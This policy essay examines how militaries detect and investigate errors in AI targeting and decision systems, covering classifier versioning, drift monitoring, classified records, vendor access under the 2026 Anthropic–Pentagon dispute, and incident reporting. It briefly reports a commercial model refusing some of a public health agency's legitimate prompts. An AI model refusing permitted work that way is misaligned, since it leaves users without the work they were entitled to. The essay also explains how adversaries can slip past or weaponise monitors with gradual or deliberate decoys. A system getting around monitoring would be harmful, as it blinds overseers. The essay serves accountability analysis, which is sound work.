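A new software version may have a new error rate, so results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. A unit that checks 40 engagements a week would need nearly ten weeks to complete the 383 checks needed to detect a rise in errors from 5 to 8 percent. If its classifier changes every two weeks, the unit can make only 80 checks on each version. With 80 checks, it can detect a rise to about 12 percent but will usually miss anything smaller.

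GAO counted six modifications to Patriot's software during the 1990–91 conflict, each requiring a shutdown of at least one to two hours. Davis mentions only two after the system began engaging Scuds. Even two modifications would mean that three software versions were used against at most 81 missiles, the number Iraq reportedly launched, for an average of at most 27 per version. That is too few to detect a rise in failures from 5 to 15 percent, even if the Army had known the outcome of every engagement.

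Drones in Ukraine have changed faster. Since 2022, Russian and Ukrainian forces have repeatedly changed radio frequencies, navigation methods and guidance software to defeat each other's countermeasures, often within weeks. A new radio frequency doesn't affect how an image classifier processes images, so it need not restart the count for the classifier. The log should therefore record a version number for each component as well as for the whole drone.

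When the classifier changes, a unit can still use some of its old evidence. It stores pictures of objects whose identity patrols have confirmed, and tests every new version on them before the drones fly. For example, if the old version mislabeled 12 of 300 confirmed objects and the new one mislabels 40, the unit knows within minutes that something has gone wrong. Developers must keep these pictures out of the training data, or the new version may have memorized the answers. A good score also shows only how well the new version would have worked in the conditions when the pictures were taken.

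Another method is to update half the drones first and assign missions to the two halves at random. Both versions then face the same weather and the same enemy, so a difference in their error rates probably comes from the software. However, half the unit flies with the inferior version for a while. At Dhahran, engineers already knew what was wrong and how to correct it, so waiting to compare two versions would have made no sense. The method is better suited to a retrained classifier whose effects nobody can predict.

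### An enemy that causes the drift

Data in combat can drift because the enemy adapts, as criminals do to a bank's fraud detection, but the enemy may have far more resources. Suppose a drone unit's monitor shows that the share of vehicles labeled "launcher" has jumped from 3 to 10 percent. The unit can't tell from that number alone whether the vehicles are real launchers, decoys or trucks carrying pipes.

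Investigators need evidence that distinguishes these causes. An inflatable launcher looks right to a camera but may lack the heat of a real engine in infrared. Pipe trucks appear when farmers are working and continue to appear after the army moves away. The enemy is likely to place more decoys where the unit has recently attacked, because decoys there have succeeded in drawing missiles. None of these signs is conclusive. An enemy can, for example, put a heater inside a decoy.

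Spoofed navigation signals are sometimes easier to identify. Suppose false satellite signals cause a drone to place itself 2 kilometers north of its true position and load the settings for the wrong region. The log would show clean pictures and wrong settings, much as it would after an operator's mistake. But if the drone also has an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from measured motion and receives no outside signals, the two positions will suddenly differ. Inertial systems also drift, but usually gradually, so a jump of 2 kilometers in one second points to the satellite signal. Investigators can make this comparison only if the recorder keeps both positions, rather than just the drone's final estimate.

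An enemy who knows how a monitor works can also avoid setting it off. Suppose the monitor compares the labels of 200 vehicles each week with those of 200 from the week before. The enemy adds decoys slowly, so that the share labeled "launcher" rises by one percentage point a week, from 3 to 15 percent. The chance of an alarm is about 8 percent at the first step and 6 percent at the last, hardly more than the normal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A monitor that compared each week's labels with those of 1,000 vehicles from the original reference period would almost certainly raise an alarm by the twelfth week. A unit should keep the old reference data even after it has accepted new conditions as normal.

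An enemy can also trigger alarms on purpose. If commanders switch off a classifier whenever its monitor raises an alarm, the enemy can put it out of use with a few dozen cheap decoys. The enemy gains less if the rules instead require a closer check after an alarm and keep the system running under tighter human approval.

An accident may also look like deception. At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriot missiles launched in 1991 went toward debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations. Many of those targets were pieces of Iraqi Scuds that broke up as they fell. The pieces worked as decoys, although the committee attributed them to the Scuds' poor design. An investigator who knew only that the errors had helped Iraq might have wrongly inferred that Iraq had planned them.

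An enemy may claim credit for a mistake as well. On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) noted that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that the cause was under investigation. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June three men said on Iranian state television that their flight into Kuwait had confused the defenders. Iran benefits from that story whether or not it is true. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI caused the shootdowns. Investigators could test the claim against radar tracks showing where the Iranian aircraft were when the Kuwaitis fired, together with records of what the Kuwaitis could see.

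### What war reveals that tests miss

Combat also produces evidence that test programs can miss. Patriot's designers expected it to stay in one place for a few hours, and batteries ran for days only in war. The Israeli recordings revealed the clock error under those conditions, and the Army ran an endurance test afterward. If the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft in 2003 was one in 20,000 per flight, a test with 500 flights would have had a 97.5 percent chance of producing no shootdowns.

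Ukraine has collected such evidence on a large scale while under attack. OCHI, a nonprofit system, gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored 2 million hours of footage since 2022. The collection was growing by five or six terabytes a day. In January 2026, Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let its allies train AI models on its combat data.

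Much of this footage exists because people fly the drones by video. The drone sends the picture to the pilot's screen, where the crew can record it, so the recording survives even if the drone explodes. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones trail a thin optical fiber that carries the video despite radio jamming. A drone that selects its own target can work without a radio or fiber link, which is a major reason to build one. It may then hit the right target or the wrong one without sending anyone the picture it used. The more a weapon relies on autonomy to overcome jamming, the more its designers have to plan separately for recovering its log.

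A video archive also lacks information that a decision log would hold. Video can show that a drone struck a truck full of pipes, but investigators still need the classifier's version, labels and scores to learn whether the software or the pilot chose the truck. If the archive has the footage the classifier received, at close to its original quality, engineers can run a saved copy of the classifier on it.

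The archive may also be biased toward successful strikes. Ukraine gives drone units points for hits confirmed on video, and units can exchange the points for equipment. Crews therefore have a strong reason to upload a strike on a tank and little reason to upload one on a decoy. This bias may not matter to developers who want more examples of tanks, but it would distort error rates measured from the archive. To reduce it, units could also earn points for uploading complete footage from randomly chosen flights, whatever the drone hit.

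## Who can examine the records when they are classified?

Even if the drone's log reaches headquarters intact, anyone who wants to know why the classifier labeled irrigation pipes a rocket launcher still needs permission to read the log. They will probably also need several other records, which different offices hold on different networks.

A US security clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but they may read particular material only if their current work requires it, a condition called "need to know". The most sensitive sources and weapons have compartments with their own access lists, and an analyst with a top secret clearance may not know that a given compartment exists.

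### What each party can see

The table shows what the main candidates for a diagnosis can usually see. Contracts and orders can change the details.

| Who | Usually sees | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Their own screens, orders and strikes | Other units' errors and the training data |
| Program office, which buys and maintains the system | Versions, test results and fault reports | The intelligence behind a strike, and outcomes that units don't report |
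| Operational testers | Trials with known right answers | Combat records, unless they order them |
| Vendor | Training data, the model's internals and its own tests | Inputs and outcomes from combat |
| Inspectors general | Records they request for an inquiry, unless the secretary of defense blocks it on security grounds | Specialists in AI, and often a reason to start looking |
| Congress | Classified reports and briefings | Raw logs and the staff to analyze them |
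| Outside researchers | Wreckage, satellite images, witnesses and leaks | Logs, versions and target files |

In the pipe truck case, the officer knows what the screen displayed, the program office knows which version ran, and the vendor knows that launchers in the training pictures always stood beside earthworks. No one listed in the table normally has all three pieces of information.

### How separate networks hide a pattern

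The US military keeps unclassified, secret and top secret material on separate networks. Staff move files between them through a controlled gateway, called a cross-domain solution, that inspects each file against a set of rules. Sending a file to a less secret network is harder than sending it to a more secret one, because it requires a check that the file contains nothing too sensitive for its destination.

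Checking records for secrets before release is easiest when they are short and have fixed fields, such as a label, a score and a version number. Software can't reliably tell whether 20 hours of video shows a secret airfield in the corner of one frame, so a person may have to watch it all. A trained model is even harder to release, because nobody can read its parameters and confirm that it memorized nothing secret during training.

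When each office sees only a few cases, it may miss an error they all share. Suppose ten units have each checked 8 dusk engagements, and the error rate at dusk has risen from 5 to 15 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a unit needs to find at least 3 errors to raise an alarm, and its chance of finding that many is about 11 percent. The chance that none of the ten units raises an alarm is about one in three. If somebody pools the 80 checks, 8 errors are enough to raise an alarm, and the chance of detecting the rise is 93 percent.

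Separating the fields of each record can hide a pattern completely. Suppose engineers trained version 7 of the classifier on pictures from sensor A, and version 8 on pictures from a newer, secret sensor B. Both versions now run on both sensors, with these invented results:

| Errors | Sensor A | Sensor B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Version 8 | 18 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
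| Total | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 |

The program office knows only the versions, so it sees an error rate of 10 percent for each one. Intelligence staff who know only the sensors also see 10 percent for each sensor. An analyst with both fields would see that each version fails on the sensor it was not trained for, and the unit could then fix most of the problem by matching versions to sensors.

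Pooling the dusk results would take little effort, since each unit has to send only its number of checks and its number of errors. Matching versions to sensors requires someone who is allowed to see both fields for every engagement. The matching also produces a more sensitive document. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something new, and a table showing exactly when a classifier fails would be useful to an enemy.

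### What Anthropic could observe

A 2026 dispute revealed an unusual amount of detail about what an AI vendor can see on military networks. Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

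The Pentagon had used versions of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, Anthropic's role on military systems ends when it delivers the model. The company can't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A safeguard on Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the other case, adds that the company can't operate or access any system that monitors the model while it runs.

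Much of this comes from an Anthropic executive's declaration. It is still good evidence, because the government did not contradict it despite having access to the systems and a strong motive to do so. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a March 17 declaration that Anthropic might alter the model or cut off access during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

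Anthropic's lack of access makes it easier for investigators to establish which model ran on the day of a strike. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Investigators can therefore replay the model's decisions if somebody kept a copy. However, on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. NDTV reports that the military had used the company's tools in its Iran operations. Any component that deleted the model without archiving it can no longer replay decisions from those operations.

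The disadvantage is that the people who trained the model don't learn how it fails. The court order describes a case in which they did. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of this and worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. But users can easily notice and report a refusal. If an assistant wrongly identifies a clinic as a weapons depot, its answer looks normal, and the vendor won't hear of the mistake unless the military discovers and reports it.

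### What OpenAI arranged

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same week the Anthropic talks broke down. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and updated on March 2, describes a cloud-only service in which OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers it can update, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its "red lines", which include domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

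Under the published terms, OpenAI can observe much more than Anthropic could. But those terms concern forbidden uses, and a permitted use can still produce a wrong answer. A classifier that detects attempts to control a weapon would rightly allow a request to summarize intelligence reports, and it might not flag a summary that mistakes a clinic for a depot. The terms also don't specify whether OpenAI receives the outcomes of strikes, how long it keeps logs, or what its cleared staff may tell colleagues without clearances. Because the service runs only in the cloud, it isn't an example of how to monitor a classifier on a drone.

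### The vendor clause in NSPM-11

The White House issued NSPM-11 three months after OpenAI published its terms. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing and evaluation.

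The clause limits a vendor's power over a system but does not mention observation. A vendor could read every log, or run a classifier that only records what it detects, and still comply. A classifier that blocks requests prevents some uses of the system, so the government would have to know about it and approve it. The same probably applies to any major update. OpenAI's safety software could meet this condition if the Pentagon approved it in the contract. The public terms predate the memorandum and don't show whether the parties have changed the arrangement since.

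The clause does not give a vendor the right to observe its model, so vendor monitoring depends on what each contract allows. Even a vendor with access needs approval before it repairs anything.

The government has serious reasons for these limits. In a March 2 memorandum quoted in the California order, Michael wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors. A company that reads prompts can also learn about targets and plans, which creates another place they can leak from. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in Anthropic's other case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block work the department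 considered authorized.

The two rulings concern different statutes. The California court set aside one designation because its statute requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The statute in the Washington case also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Training a fault out of a model also changes its behavior, so a cautious vendor would ask for written approval first.

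The companies argue that they know how their models fail. In a January email quoted in the California order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the company's proposed limits on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The court noted that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when the models act with little supervision. Such divergence is close to misalignment, and the people who trained the model are often best placed to recognize it.

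Another episode in the case could discourage vendors from looking for faults. Michael's memorandum gave as one reason that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. The phrase referred to a remark that one executive made to another software vendor. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not show whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. The judge wrote that asking probing questions does not make a vendor a potential adversary. Still, an engineer who suspects a fault has to ask how the military used the model, and may now decide not to ask.

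Vendors should not run the inquiry themselves, because they gain if it blames the operators. They can help without seeing the original records if the military gives them a disguised test case:

1. Cleared analysts replay the logged prompt on the classified copy of the model until they know how often the error recurs.
2. They replace the real names, places and sources with invented ones, and replay the edited prompt just as many times.
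3. If the error still recurs, a security officer reviews the edited prompt and releases it.
4. The vendor runs it on its own copy of the same version and examines the model's internals.

The replay in the second step checks that the disguise hasn't changed the model's answer. If changing one place name makes the error disappear, analysts learn that the name contributed to it, but they may be unable to show the vendor the fault. Images are harder to disguise because editing them can remove the feature that misled the classifier or add a new one.

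### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The Pentagon announced an investigation a few weeks before approving its revised targeting doctrine in April. The June report mentions the announcement but no findings. The existence of an investigation does not establish what went wrong, or that AI had any part in it.

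Press accounts have blamed outdated target data, and the military used Claude in its Iran operations, but neither shows that an AI system proposed, ranked or checked this target. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". That statement is about AI in general, and it would still be true if software had put the school on a list that a person then approved.

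The wide use of AI in the campaign is weak evidence that AI caused the error in this strike. If software helped prepare nine in ten targets, it would also appear in the files of about nine in ten accurate strikes. To attribute the error, investigators need records that distinguish between the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| A person chose the site from an outdated entry, without AI | The target file, with the author and date of every change |
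| Software proposed or ranked the site from the same entry | The software's inputs, version and output |
| Software flagged a conflict, and somebody dismissed it | A record of the screen and the operator's actions |
| The weapon was meant for the naval base and missed | The planned aim point and the weapon's flight data |

Satellite images of the craters can help outsiders judge whether a weapon missed, but not which of the other three causes was responsible. Even if software ranked the school highly, it may have been working as designed on a false entry. More automation might have prevented the strike. Several targeting experts have suggested that software could check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person to any conflict.

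Outsiders can't easily check whether the officers followed their own procedures either. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, and the latest public version dates from 2018.

### No public list of reviews or incidents

The Pentagon used to say more about the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. In 2023, after the department revised the directive, officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop whether any particular weapon had gone through a review, and gave no explicit reason for refusing. One said the new process had begun but the details were "not unclassified".

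The Pentagon has a plausible reason to withhold the names of weapons, since an enemy who learns that a drone can choose targets by itself will know that jamming its radio link may not stop it. But the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviewed, approved, rejected and exempted by waiver each year without naming any. These totals would at least show whether reviewers ever reject a proposal, although few rejections might only mean that weak proposals never reach them.

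The United States also has no public register of military AI incidents. Researchers must piece cases together from court files, press reports and leaks, which overrepresent spectacular failures. If an officer stops a drone just before it attacks a truck carrying pipes, the incident will probably never appear in these sources, although such near misses could reveal a pattern before anyone dies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 offers a partial remedy. It would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and require systems to keep records of target selection "data and logic" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The logic could be a list of the rules that applied if the weapon follows written rules, but for a neural network it could mean anything from a single score to a saved copy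 of the model. Of these neural network records, only the copy would let investigators test a suspected cause.

Liang calls the draft's path through Congress uncertain. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. A classified repository would still help investigators who have access to it, even if outsiders never saw it.

### What an enemy could learn from a log

The case for secrecy is strongest for the details that make a log useful. The drone's pictures reveal its camera's resolution and the height and angle it films from. An enemy who has seen the classifier's scores could build several decoys and choose one that scores above the alarm threshold. An enemy who learns that the classifier mistakes pipe trucks for launchers at dusk could use such trucks to draw missiles, and could perhaps disguise a real launcher as a load of pipes.

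These reasons are stronger for some facts than for others. The number of errors in a year reveals much less than the pictures do. A weakness also becomes less sensitive once engineers have removed it from every fielded copy, which is why GAO could publish a detailed account of Patriot's clock error in 1992. But a fault that came from shared training data may remain in other systems, so officials have to check those systems before releasing the details.

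Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. Executive Order 13526, which set the rules for classification in 2009, barred officials from classifying information to hide mistakes. Outsiders can't check whether officials obeyed without seeing the withheld information, which is the main reason to give some independent people access.

### Giving more people access

Cleared independent evaluators could examine the full records and publish a short conclusion that reveals no sources or weaknesses. They might come from the "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a group of specialists from outside government that NSPM-11 tells agencies to begin setting up. But the memorandum describes the reserve as support for federal efforts and does not give it power to investigate. Clearances also take time. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top secret facility clearance.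 Evaluators therefore need to be cleared before a war if they are to examine incidents that happen in it.

Evaluators' independence depends on who chooses the records. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity. Military evaluators should be able to request complete logs, draw their own random samples and choose which versions to replay. They should also be free to publish whether the military gave them everything they asked for.

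The Pentagon's operational test office already has some of this independence. But Liang reports that its staff was cut in 2025 and that the latest budget request would reduce its funding by two thirds. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials discuss NSPM-11 in separate essays. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, explains that the memorandum moves testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies, and warns that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon policy official, doubts that people will trust the administration to carry out its own rules. In-house testers can see more than outsiders, but fewer people may believe their reassurances.

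Military aviation has a way to get candid testimony. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two inquiries. A safety board tries to prevent future accidents. It can promise witnesses confidentiality and keeps its analysis privileged, so commanders can't use it to discipline people and litigants normally can't obtain it. A separate accident board collects evidence for a report that the Air Force can release. Both boards can use factual evidence such as flight data.

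In the pipe truck case, the officer might admit to a safety board that he approved the strike after four seconds, and a vendor's engineer might admit that the team had never tested trucks beside earthworks. Both boards would receive the log. But the method suits a crash better than a mistaken strike, because the dead in a military crash are usually the service's own people, whereas a strike may kill foreign civilians, whose families would see only the released report. If the fault were explained only in the privileged analysis, other vendors couldn't learn from it either. A rule could protect what witnesses said while requiring the accident board to publish the technical cause once the fault was no longer dangerous.

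Classified reports let Congress examine details that the public can't see, but existing laws require reports on approvals and waivers, not errors. Even when a law specifies what a report must contain, the report can leave it out. The law behind one of the Anthropic designations required the secretary of defense to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but the California court found that his six identical notices didn't include this. Reports on a weapon's mistakes would be harder to fill with standard phrases if they had to state how many engagements occurred, how many were checked and how many errors were found.

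Under NSPM-11, the security agencies were also to begin joint exchanges of AI data and models by October 3, 2026, which users could reach from several enclaves, meaning separately protected parts of the networks. The memorandum describes the exchanges as a resource for shared missions and does not mention incident logs. Agencies could add these logs so that a cleared analyst could compare versions 7 and 8 of the classifier on both sensors. Spies would want such a collection, so its owners might have to keep the pictures in their original compartments and let approved programs run there and send back only counts. The exchange would also have to include confirmed outcomes, because an analyst with only the models and their inputs can reproduce a label without learning that it was wrong.
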